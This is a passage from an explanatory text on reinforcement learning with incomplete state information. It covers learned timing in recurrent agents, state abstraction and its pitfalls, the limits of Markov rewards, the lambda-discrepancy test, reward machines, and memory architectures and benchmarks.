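A network may be able to learn a suitable time code itself. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested this with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The researchers simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a reward 6 to 14 steps later, with each step representing 0.2 seconds. In one version the reward always came, and in the other it was omitted without any signal in 10% of trials.

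In the second version, a step without a reward can be evidence that none is coming. The chance that there will be no reward is 10% when the odour appears. Given the distribution of delays, it rises to about 21% after ten steps without a reward, about 70% after thirteen and 100% after fourteen. An ideal observer would track this with a belief state, a list of probabilities for the situations it might be in. Here the list has 25 entries, one for each relevant moment of the delay or of the pause between trials.

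In the version where the reward always comes, a long wait makes it more certain that the reward is about to arrive, so a late reward causes a smaller TD error than an early one. In the version where the reward is sometimes missing, a long wait makes it more likely that none will come, so a late reward causes a larger error. Dopamine activity in mice shows both patterns. The networks also showed both, after learning only to predict value from the odours and rewards by TD learning, without any information about the 25 situations.

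Training also made the networks' internal activity more like the belief state. A weighted sum of the activity of 50 units accounted for 61% of the variance in beliefs in the first version and 67% in the second, up from 38% and 41% before training. But a network needed only two units to predict value correctly, and networks that small encoded beliefs much less well. An agent can therefore learn enough about time to predict its reward without fully encoding the belief state.

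Networks with fixed random connections, in which TD learning adjusted only the final weighted sum, predicted value nearly as well when the connections had a suitable starting scale. An odour set off a long, varied response in these networks, which served as a clock for the weighted sum. But their activity took about 200 steps to settle after an odour, whereas the ideal belief returns to its resting state after 15.

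Hennig and colleagues also found that individual units in their trained networks responded at particular times after an event, and that this tuning became less precise as time passed. Microstimuli are designed to have this property, but the networks had it without being designed to, so the modeller may not need to build it in. These experiments tested only prediction, since nothing the simulated animal did could affect its rewards.

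### Keeping time by moving

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) studied agents that had to act at the right time. The agent looks at a simulated screen, where a "Ready" signal flashes and a "Set" signal follows 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval between the signals.

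One agent used a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. It learned the task almost perfectly and could reproduce intervals it had not seen in training. Its internal activity worked like a counter, rising between "Ready" and "Set" and then falling back to its starting level over the second interval. As in Hennig's experiments, the memory needed no training. An LSTM with fixed random connections did equally well once the rest of the agent had learned to use it.

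The other agent, which had no internal memory, also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. Its answers varied more, it made short intervals too long and long ones too short, and it did worse on new intervals. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre during the first interval, but this one moved its gaze along a fixed path after "Ready", so it could tell from the position of its gaze how much time had passed. When "Set" appeared, its gaze turned onto another path, and the further it had travelled along the first, the longer it took to reach the target.

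The same trick would work in the button example if the agent could walk along a row of three numbered cells while waiting. A policy based on labels alone could step right in cells 1 and 2 and press the button in cell 3. It would succeed every time, because the agent's movement would give each time step a different label. However, an agent that uses its position to track time cannot freely use that position for anything else.

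A recurrent network can keep time by rhythm as well as by counting. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained LSTM agents to mark a video at regular intervals, such as every fourth frame. The strongest pattern in the four-frame agent's internal activity repeated every four steps, and the agent kept time even on a blank video. The researchers compare this with theories in which rhythms in the brain measure time. The rhythm is less surprising than the comparison suggests, because an agent that repeats an action every four steps without outside help must have something inside it that repeats too. The intervals were also short, from two to five steps.

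More recent results suggest that timing by movement is hard to learn in some tasks. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) places agents in a small simulated kitchen. An oven runs for either a short or a long time, and the agent must take the soup to one of two counters, depending on how long the oven ran. A network without memory learned to deliver soup in every run, but it reliably distinguished short from long oven times in only 8.3% of them. LSTMs with 125 and 256 units did so in 100% and 97.9% of runs, respectively.

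The paper contrasts this result with the earlier success of the memoryless agent, which it attributes to information about time provided by TD learning. The gaze recordings suggest a more direct explanation. TD learning can train an agent to follow a useful path, but during a trial the agent's position shows how much time has passed. The kitchen may be harder because the agent has to go to the oven for the soup before choosing a counter, and may then lose the information about time that its earlier position provided.

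Another kitchen task shows that an agent can collect a timed reward without keeping time. The soup is ready after a fixed number of steps, but no signal marks when, and the agent isn't penalized for trying to take it early. The memoryless network tried repeatedly from almost the moment the oven started. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 units generally waited until closer to the right time, although this earned them no extra reward. Repeated early attempts would fail in the button example, where the first early press ends the trial.

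## Which distinctions an agent's state can carry

What an agent's state must record depends on what the agent will use it for. For example, an agent waiting for soup to cook needs to know how long it has waited if it can try the oven only once, but not if it can keep trying.

Any agent state is a function φ of the history h. The agent computes all its values, predictions and action probabilities from φ(h), so if φ(h) = φ(h′), they are all the same after h as after h′. This holds however long the agent trains and however large its network is. If the two histories have different true values, the agent must get at least one of them wrong, as it did with the berries. (An agent that keeps learning during an episode may seem to escape the rule, because its weights change between one visit and the next. But the weights then hold information about the history, so they are part of the agent state.)

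If φ maps histories h and h′ to different states, the agent can treat them differently, but it may never learn to. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that extra distinctions also slow learning.

### From the best action to the whole future

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified ways an agent can merge states without losing information it needs. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises the results for five kinds of merging. Each condition in the table implies the ones below it, so the lower rows allow more merging.

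| What merged states must have in common | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the chance of moving to each merged group | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Action values under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
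| The best action and its value | Finds the best policy | May not converge, but its highest-valued actions are the best ones |
| The best action | Can find a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

In the last row's case, the merged states all have the same best action, so the agent can follow the best policy without telling them apart, but it may still be unable to learn that policy. For example, in a small game, the agent starts in front of two doors. Door A gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a room where pressing a button gives 1. Door B gives nothing and leads to a room where pressing a button gives 5. Leaving either room without pressing the button gives nothing, and γ is 0.9. Door A is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and door B is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

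Pressing is the best action in both rooms, so suppose that φ gives them the same label, "room". The agent can still follow the best policy, which is to take door B and then press. But Q-learning stores only one value for pressing in "room". If the agent tries the doors equally often, this value settles around 3, so the agent estimates door A at 0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2 and door B at 2.7, and prefers door A. Changing how often it explores each door would not help, because both estimates include the same room value and door A's estimate is always 0.5 higher.

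Once the agent mostly uses door A, the value of "room" falls towards 1 and the agent's estimate for door A falls towards 1.4, which is correct. The agent then accurately predicts the rewards for what it does, but it earns less than a third of what it could. A method that tried whole policies and compared their total rewards would find the better door. Walsh and colleagues likewise note that policy search may still work when Q-learning fails in this way.

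In a larger example, each state of a grid world consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent needs only one coordinate to preserve the best action, both coordinates to preserve that action's value as well, and both coordinates and the colour to preserve all the optimal action values. But standard planning methods that use only the one coordinate produce a policy that is not optimal in the full grid world.

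Researchers call the condition in the top row *bisimulation*, or model reduction. The groups can be found by repeated splitting. In the button task with three blank steps, pressing gives a reward only on the third step, so that step gets its own group. Waiting on the second step leads to the third, while waiting on the first does not, so these two must also be separated, and the resulting groups match the states of the counter.

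An agent can act well in this task with fewer distinctions. It should wait on both of the first two steps, and if γ is 1, waiting is worth 1 and pressing is worth 0 on both. Merging these steps into a single state, "early", therefore preserves the best action and all the optimal action values. But an agent that knows only that it is early cannot predict whether the reward is one step away or two.

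The two states "early" and "press now" are enough for the agent to choose its action, but not to update its state correctly. If the agent remembers only "early" and another blank step arrives, the new state could be either one, and the agent cannot tell which without counting. An agent that keeps a running summary of its history therefore has to separate histories that call for the same action now but different actions later.

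*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends part of the classification to functions of the history. In the paper, a representation is *self-predictive* if it predicts the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value. Such a representation also preserves the optimal action values, but a representation can preserve those values without being self-predictive. For example, the state "early" has the right action values but cannot predict whether the next state will be "early" or "press now".

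A stronger kind of representation also predicts the next observation, and can update itself from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. This kind is always self-predictive, but a self-predictive representation can leave out observations that don't matter, such as a lamp that blinks on every second step and has no effect on the rewards.

Predicting its own next value is not enough to make a representation useful. A φ that maps every history to the same constant does this perfectly. Ni and colleagues prove that the reward prediction comes for free, however, if the representation also supports the correct optimal action values. Writing z for φ(h) and z′ for its next value, one can rearrange the Bellman equation to give

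r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[ max Q(z′, a′) ], with the maximum over the next action a′

Everything on the right depends only on z and a, so the expected reward does too.

All these conditions concern an agent that has yet to learn or plan. If its policy is already fixed, φ may be able to discard more. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied agents built on large language models, which usually receive the full text of their past observations and actions at every step. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for short programs that update a compact state, and required only that the same model succeed about as often with it as with the full history. In tests on ten families of text-based tasks, the compact states reduced the average input by up to 71% in household tasks and 57% in science tasks. Success was 1.7 percentage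 points higher than with the full history, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to +5.3, so the difference could be due to chance.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the drop in the success rate is at most the difference between the two agents' action probabilities, summed over the steps of an episode. Close imitation therefore guarantees similar success, but they do not require the agent to take the same actions as before, since many tasks have several solutions. The trap with the two doors does not arise here, because the model does not relearn its policy from the compact states.

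### What an agent can do without the missing distinction

If φ merges situations that require different actions, the agent needs more memory to act optimally. Singh and colleagues examined how much an agent loses without memory. In their example with two situations behind one label, an agent that can tell them apart earns 10, one that chooses by coin flip earns 0, and one that always takes the best fixed action earns −8. For a reward of R and a penalty of −R, the agent that can tell the situations apart earns 2γR/(1 − γ) more than the one with the best fixed action.

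Taking the wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards reduces the return only from 10 to 8. The gap is 18 because the agent with a fixed action makes this mistake at every step after the first, and so loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. In general, an agent that gives up at most ε of action value at each step loses at most ε/(1 − γ) overall. Merging two situations can still cause an arbitrarily large loss, because a large enough R makes ε arbitrarily large. When the merged situations nearly agree, the loss is limited. Chittepu and colleagues cite 2016 work by Abel and others that establishes such bounds for approximate forms of merging.

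A very small memory can also help a lot. In the example from Singh and colleagues, an agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8, without working out which situation it started in. If it starts with the wrong action, it receives the penalty once and the reward at every later step.

Merging states also makes it harder to define the best policy. In an ordinary MDP, one policy maximises the value of every state. Singh and colleagues prove that such a policy may not exist when labels cover several situations. Suppose the immediate reward for door A rises from 0.5 to 10. Always taking door A then gives the start a value of 10.9, but the label "room" a value of only 1, because the agent only ever sees the poorer room. Always taking door B gives the start a value of 4.5 and "room" a value of 5. Neither policy is better for both labels, because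 the choice of door changes what the label "room" refers to as well as what the agent earns.

Singh and colleagues recommend comparing policies by their average reward per step instead. Weighting each label's discounted value by how often the agent visits that label gives a total equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so both measures rank policies in the same order. Finding the best memoryless policy is still difficult. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

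### Tasks that no reward on the states can specify

In the berry example, the rewards were fixed and the state labels carried too little information for the policy. In other cases, the labels are enough for the desired policy, but the designer cannot define a reward on them that makes it better than every other policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, gives the example of an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but should then always move that way. Four policies do this, and each needs only the current cell. Yet no reward that depends only on the cell and the move can make all four better than every other policy.

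One reason such a task can fail is trivial. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches must have the same value from the start, so no reward can separate them. Abel and colleagues also describe a more interesting failure, in which the agent has two states and two actions and should use each action in exactly one state. Suppose that it alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and can press button 1 or button 2 in each. Let V₁₂ be the value from the start of pressing 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. Each room's button contributes its own discounted rewards, whatever the agent does in the other room, and so

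V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

The designer wants the two policies on the left to be better than the two on the right. That would make the left-hand sum larger, which is impossible.

If the state also included the last button pressed, the designer could easily specify the task by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. On the original states, this reward is non-Markovian because whoever assigns it has to remember the agent's last action. The agent could follow either acceptable policy without remembering anything.

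Abel and colleagues prove that such cases exist for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. The theorem covers only rewards that depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, so it does not rule out rewards that depend on more of the history. Abel and colleagues exclude those partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

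They also show how to find a suitable reward when one exists. The value of a policy is a sum in which each reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent receives it. For a known environment and policy, these expected counts are fixed, so the value is linear in the unknown rewards. The designer can then write the task as a set of linear inequalities, and a standard program either solves them or shows that they have no solution. For a set of acceptable policies, the designer only needs to compare each one with the policies that differ from it in a single action.

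Tasks without a suitable reward also occur outside special cases. The researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These tasks were random, and the tasks people want agents to perform may be easier or harder to specify.

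The result bears on the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes how later work clarified when the hypothesis holds. Bowling and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences over outcomes and prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth, temporal indifference, involves the discount factor. One of the axioms requires that any two outcomes be comparable, so someone who considers happiness and justice incomparable would reject it.

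Only some of the limits on reward come from a state that leaves out the past. Adding history to the state resolves the two-room example, but it would not answer someone who thinks two goods are incomparable. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that Markov rewards cannot capture goals that involve attitudes to risk or several separate criteria, and Miura (2022) proves that rewards with several components can express more than single numbers can.

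### Detecting a missing distinction

An agent cannot compare φ(h) with the true environment state, which it never sees. But it can estimate the same values in two ways that agree only if its states are adequate. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) base a test on this in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, using TD(λ), a family of learning rules that differ in how far they look ahead. This λ is unrelated to the factor by which a diminishing reward shrinks.

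One-step TD learning relies on a stored value after a single reward, whereas an n-step target first uses n actual rewards:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

TD(λ) averages these targets, giving the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. It is one-step TD learning at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 it uses complete returns and does not rely on stored values. The λ-discrepancy is how much the action values from two settings of λ differ, measured for example by the root-mean-square difference over the labels and actions that the agent encounters.

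For example, suppose that in the two-door game the reward for door A is set back to 0.5, and that the agent picks a door at random and always presses the button.

| Action | One-step TD (λ = 0) | Complete returns (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Door A | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Door B | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Press in "room" | 3.0 | 3.0 |

One-step TD learning and complete returns give estimates that differ by 1.8 for each door, because only TD learning uses the value of the merged label "room". If the rooms had separate labels, both methods would give 1.4 and 4.5 for the two doors. The problem would not show up in a comparison of the start's value alone, since the two doors average 2.95 under both methods.

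Complete returns also favour the right door here. This may help explain Loch and Singh's finding, reported in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, that Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning with a longer look-ahead, often performs very well without memory.

The same test distinguishes the berry from the slot machine that gives the same average reward. With ten visits per episode, one-step TD learning values the middle cell at 0.332 in both cases, but complete returns average 0.09 for the berry and 0.332 for the slot machine.

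Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP, but it can also be zero for some policies when the labels are inadequate. In their T-maze, the colour of the first square, blue or red, shows which way the agent must turn at the far end of a corridor, but all the corridor squares look alike. An agent that turns up or down with equal probability reaches the goal half the time from either colour, so the estimates agree. If it turns up with probability 2/3, it succeeds in 2/3 of episodes that start on blue and 1/3 of those that start on red. One-step TD learning still predicts 1/2 for both colours, because episodes of both kinds pass through the same corridor label. Allen and colleagues also prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost every policy does, so a small random change to the agent's behaviour should reveal it.

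In some exceptional tasks, no policy produces a discrepancy between the two estimates, even though the agent needs memory. In Allen and colleagues' Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours in turn and must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Neither colour is informative by itself, so every label has an expected return of zero and the two estimates always agree. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules was usually enough to produce a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues argue that such tasks are rare, but a discrepancy of zero is still weaker evidence that an agent doesn't need memory than a clear discrepancy is that it does.

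A discrepancy shows that the agent's state is missing information, but not which information. To find out what the agent should remember, the researchers adjusted a small memory to reduce the discrepancy, and the agent then learned better policies on several classic problems. For larger problems, they gave a recurrent network two value estimates with different settings of λ and trained it to reduce the difference between them, in addition to its usual training. They tested it on four tasks, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the game. It learned faster and reached higher scores than the same kind of network with a single value estimate. In the larger of two tasks that involve collecting samples from rocks, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved, while the agent with two estimates learned to do better.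 The proofs apply to value estimates that have converged, so they do not guarantee that the method will work during training.

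## Adding the past to the state

When an agent's state leaves out something important about the past, the obvious fix is to add it. How hard this is depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knows exactly which facts matter can add them by hand. One who knows only which events are relevant can have the agent work out how they combine. One who knows neither can train a network to summarize the history.

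### One bit per berry

In the three-cell example, the designer can add two bits to the cell's label, one per berry. Each bit changes from 0 to 1 when the agent arrives at that berry's cell and eats it. Three cells and four settings of the bits make 12 combinations, but the agent can reach only 8, because it can never be in L with the left berry uneaten or in R with the right berry uneaten.

The reward now depends only on the current state and the agent's move. Going from C to L gives 1 if the left bit is 0 and nothing if it is 1. Because the reward comes on arrival, one step after the choice, the Bellman equation takes the form

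V(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s) (r(s, s′) + V(s′)), summing over the possible next states s′

Here V(s) excludes any reward the agent has just received. With only the right berry left, C has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so L has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 just after the agent eats the left berry. At the start, C has value 0.9 × (1 + 0.81) = 1.629.

| Berries eaten | Value of C | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
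| Neither | 1.629 | unreachable | unreachable |
| Left only | 0.900 | 0.810 | unreachable |
| Right only | 0.900 | unreachable | 0.810 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the true values under the best policy. The same equation also gives the correct values for the "always left" and coin-flip policies. TD learning and Q-learning work normally on the enlarged state.

The drawback is its size. With n berries, there can be 2ⁿ copies of each cell. When ten cells with berries surround C, there are 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 combinations, and the agent can reach 6,144 of them. An agent that uses a table has to learn separately in each copy.

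A designer who knows more about the task can sometimes add less of the past to the state. The ten berries are alike and equally far from C, so the agent can visit them in a fixed order. It then needs only a counter from 0 to 10 to earn the full 4.161. But the counter works only while the agent keeps to that order. If it explores, a count of three doesn't show which three berries are gone, so the same trip at the same count may or may not earn a reward.

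For a diminishing reward, the state must include a visit count instead of a bit, and the count has no upper limit. In practice, the designer can stop counting once the reward is negligible. A reward that starts at 10 and halves after each visit is worth less than 0.01 by the eleventh visit. If λ is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the reward takes almost 700 visits to fall that low.

### Reward machines

One bit per event is wasteful when only a few combinations of events matter. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a more economical way to record progress. A reward machine is a small automaton with a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. At each step, a separate function reports which relevant events have just occurred, such as the agent reaching a certain place. The automaton then moves to its next state and outputs a reward, both of which depend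 only on its current state and those events. (In the general version, it outputs a whole reward function instead of a number.)

Suppose five cells lie in a row, with a key in cell 1 and a door in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key.

| Automaton state | Event | Next automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
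| No key | Agent reaches the door | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent reaches the door | Finished | 1 |

The agent has to go left from cell 3 at first and go right from it after coming back, so a deterministic policy that sees only the cell's label never earns anything. Pairing the label with the automaton's state makes the reward Markovian, and two automaton states are enough until the task is finished. The two berry bits also form a reward machine, with four states.

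A reward machine is a finite automaton, so it can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it therefore can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. This rules out a reward that keeps diminishing with every visit, but not one that stops diminishing after ten. A reward machine can also express a timed reward if the delay has an upper limit.

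The main advantage of a reward machine over a set of bits is that the agent can use its structure to learn faster. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), uses each move to learn about every automaton state. Suppose that the agent takes action a in cell s and arrives in s′. For each automaton state u, the algorithm looks up the reward rᵤ and the next automaton state u′ that would have resulted, and then makes an ordinary Q-learning update:

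Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + η (rᵤ + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)), with the maximum over a′

If u′ is "finished", the update leaves out the term for future value.

If the agent steps from cell 4 to the door without the key, ordinary Q-learning on the pairs records only that the step earned nothing. CRM also records that the same step would have earned 1 with the key. With η = 1, γ = 0.9 and no discount on the move that earns the reward, CRM sets the value of moving right from cell 4 with the key to 1, although the agent has never held the key. The next time the agent steps from cell 3 to cell 4, CRM sets the value of moving right from cell 3 with the key to 0.9. By the time the agent finds the key, it may already have learned the way to the door.

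These made-up experiences are accurate because holding the key doesn't change where a move takes the agent. Therefore, the usual proof that Q-learning converges to the best policy still applies. If a wall blocked the agent until it had the key, the key would have to be part of the environment's state, and CRM could not simply swap "no key" for "has key".

CRM reduces the experience the agent needs, but not the size of the table. It also makes one update per automaton state at every step, or 2ⁿ updates for n berries.

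In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, CRM learned better policies than the same algorithms without this reuse. The difference was largest for a simulated cheetah-like robot rewarded for each lap it ran back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps, but without it, the robot did no better than chance even after 30 million steps of training. A third method, which trained a separate policy for each change of automaton state, managed about six laps. It taught the robot to run to each point at full speed, so the robot overshot and lost time turning round.

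CRM was much less reliable when the robot had to pass a series of points and earned its reward only at the last one. Reusing a move for other automaton states helps only if some of them would have led to a reward, and here none would until the robot reached the final point. The method with separate policies did best on this task because it gave the robot a bonus at each point.

### Learning the automaton from experience

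CRM requires someone to supply the automaton, but Gaon and Brafman have the agent build it from its own episodes. The agent records the sequence of states and actions in each episode and where it received the reward. An automaton-learning algorithm then searches for one that separates the rewarded histories from the others. The agent adds this automaton's state to its label, replays the stored episodes to update its action values, and continues exploring. It repeats the process when new episodes contradict the automaton.

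State merging was one of two methods tried for finding the automaton. It begins with a tree in which every history has its own state, then merges states as long as this doesn't put a rewarded history together with an unrewarded one. In the key example, it can merge "nothing has happened" with "reached the door", because the same later events earn the same rewards after both. It has to keep "reached the key" separate, because reaching the door after that earns 1. Merging lets the agent generalise to histories it has not seen, but a wrong merge early on can spoil the whole automaton.

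With the other method, L*, the agent tries to act out particular histories to find out whether they earn the reward. It checks a proposed automaton by looking for an episode that contradicts it. Gaon and Brafman prove that an agent using L* eventually learns the best policy if rewards are deterministic, a finite automaton can describe them, and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

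The better method depended on how easily the agent could repeat a history. In one test, the agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. L* did much better because the agent could perform any sequence of pulls. Ordinary Q-learning earned nothing because its final policy always pulled the same lever.

In a five-by-five grid where moves often went astray, the agent earned a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains. State merging, combined with a learner that favours unfamiliar actions, approached the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent that had the correct automaton from the start. L* made little progress because the agent could seldom reproduce the histories it needed to test. But when the reward was for picking fruit immediately after two moves to the right, L* found the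 best policy and state merging did not. Neither found the best policy when both rewards were available.

Random rewards are harder still. If the same history sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, as with the slot machine, no deterministic automaton can separate the rewarded histories from the rest. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, several later methods for learning reward machines are fragile when rewards are noisy.

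Other work reduces what the designer has to supply. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) also uses L*, but learns an automaton that outputs the rewards themselves. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) builds on a version of reward machines that replaces definite events and automaton states with probabilities, which a neural network can learn. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from an ordinary-language description of the task and connects the events it mentions to what the agent sees.

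### Windows, recurrent networks and transformers

If nobody can say which events matter, the agent can keep some of its raw observations instead. The simplest method is frame stacking, which uses the last k observations as the agent state. A 2015 program that learned to play Atari games used the last four frames, which show, for example, the direction a ball is moving.

A window of two observations is enough to collect both berries. If the agent is in C and was last in L, it goes right. The window doesn't show whether the right berry is still there, but the agent can choose the best action without knowing this.

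Frame stacking fails when the important event is further back than the window reaches. By the time an agent reaches the end of a 75-square corridor in a T-maze, a window of four frames no longer includes the colour that shows which way to turn. A longer window would include it, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially with the window's length. For five cells and a window of ten frames, there are up to 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million.

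A recurrent network avoids a fixed window by keeping a running summary of constant size. Hausknecht and Stone showed in 2015 that a network with an LSTM could match the Atari program while seeing only one frame at a time. The summary can in principle hold a fact for as long as the agent needs it, but training the network to do this can be difficult.

During training, the algorithm calculates how each earlier update of the summary affected a later error. It works backwards, and each step multiplies the training signal by a factor that depends on the network's weights. If this factor is 0.9, after 75 steps the signal is 0.9⁷⁵, or about 0.0004, of its original size. If it is 1.1, the signal grows about 1,270-fold. LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler, reduce this problem with gates that can keep part of the summary almost unchanged. Programmers also often stop the backward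 calculation after a fixed number of steps to save time, so the network cannot learn directly from a later error to remember anything from before that cutoff.

Transformers keep the earlier inputs and compare them with one another directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through every step in between. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length, from 10,000 for 100 steps to a million for 1,000. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth as one reason transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. Transformers also have a limited window, although some versions extend it by storing results from earlier steps.

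### Why reward alone can be a weak teacher

Most of these agents train their memory only to reduce the error in their values or to improve their policy, and both depend on reward. In the key example, every return is zero until the agent first opens the door, so a network can predict these returns perfectly by always outputting zero, whether or not it remembers the key. The agent therefore can't learn the memory it needs to earn the reward regularly until it has received some reward.

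One way around this is to leave the memory untrained. Hennig's and Deverett's timing experiments had already shown that recurrent networks with fixed random connections could keep time. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested the idea on a much wider range of tasks, including remembering something for hundreds of steps, 18 small games, and control from images. They kept the recurrent part of the network at its initial weights and trained only the parts before and after it. In one agent, this cut the trainable weights from about 1.12 million to 332,000.

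The untrained memories performed about as well as trained ones on most tasks and modestly worse on a few. A random network responds differently to different histories, so the trained layers only have to learn which differences matter. But a random network may not preserve every difference equally well. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which agents with untrained memories failed on three tasks that involved counting or keeping a running total. A diminishing reward also requires a count, so it could be difficult for agents with untrained memories.

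### Measuring what memory adds

If an agent improves with a recurrent network, memory may not be the reason. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained simulated walking robots whose observations left out either their positions or their speeds. In several cases, recurrent agents with these incomplete observations did better than memoryless agents with full observations. Recovering the missing information cannot explain this, so something else about the recurrent network must have made learning easier. The network's size and the number of parallel simulations also affected the results considerably.

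Tao and colleagues built a benchmark, POBAX, from tasks they call memory-improvable. In such a task, an agent does better when its observations include more of the state, with the learning algorithm and network size kept about the same. In their version of Battleship, for example, the agent normally sees only whether its last shot hit. They compare it with an agent that sees the results of all its earlier shots, and with one that also sees where the ships are. An agent with a good memory should be able to match the one that sees only the results of its earlier shots.

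By this standard, the button task tests memory much better than the berry example, where an agent that flips a coin does almost as well as one with perfect memory.

*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses seven POBAX tasks to test a recurrent network designed to stop the training signal from fading. The network's summary is made of complex numbers, and the main part of each update rotates the summary without changing its length. The factor of 0.9 or 1.1 in the earlier calculation becomes a factor of size 1, so multiplying by it 75 times neither shrinks nor enlarges the signal. The paper compares three versions of the network with a GRU and with Allen and colleagues' method with two value estimates, using five training runs per task.

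The results only partly fit the explanation about fading signals. In a T-maze with a 75-square corridor, the most direct test of memory over a long delay, the new networks ended up no better than the GRU, although one learned faster at first. In RockSample on an 11-by-11 grid, where the agent uses an unreliable sensor to work out which rocks are worth collecting, the best new network earned about twice as much reward as the GRU. One version did clearly better on a walking task, but all the methods did about equally well on a running task.

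The comparison also favoured the new networks in some respects. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues adjusted several training settings separately for each version on most tasks, and collected twice as many steps before each update as they did for the GRU, except in one game. The new summaries were also twice as large, because a complex number consists of two ordinary numbers. The biggest improvement was in Craftax, a survival game, but the researchers could not reproduce Tao and colleagues' reported results there. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the rotation.

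### Giving the memory something else to predict

A better-connected network still learns slowly if rewards are rare. Training the network to also predict something besides value gives its memory a training signal at every step. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short description of their own situation. The description includes the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying, and whether its last action helped. The agent never receives it as an input.

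The researchers tested the method, STRAT, on 60 tasks in a nine-by-nine grid. The agent sees only a five-by-five area in front of it and does not know the goal or the rules. It gets a single reward at the end if it succeeds. In many of the tasks, it has to bring objects together to make a new one, so it must remember what it has already done. The researchers compared STRAT with an agent that had the same transformer memory but trained on reward alone, using ten runs of each.

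The extra predictions made the most difference on tasks of medium difficulty. Both agents solved the 15 tasks in which the goal object was already on the grid. STRAT did better on all 15 tasks in which the agent had to make the object before reaching it or picking it up. When the agent also had to place one object beside another, STRAT did better on 40% of the tasks and neither agent solved the rest. Both failed when they had to line up objects to make something.

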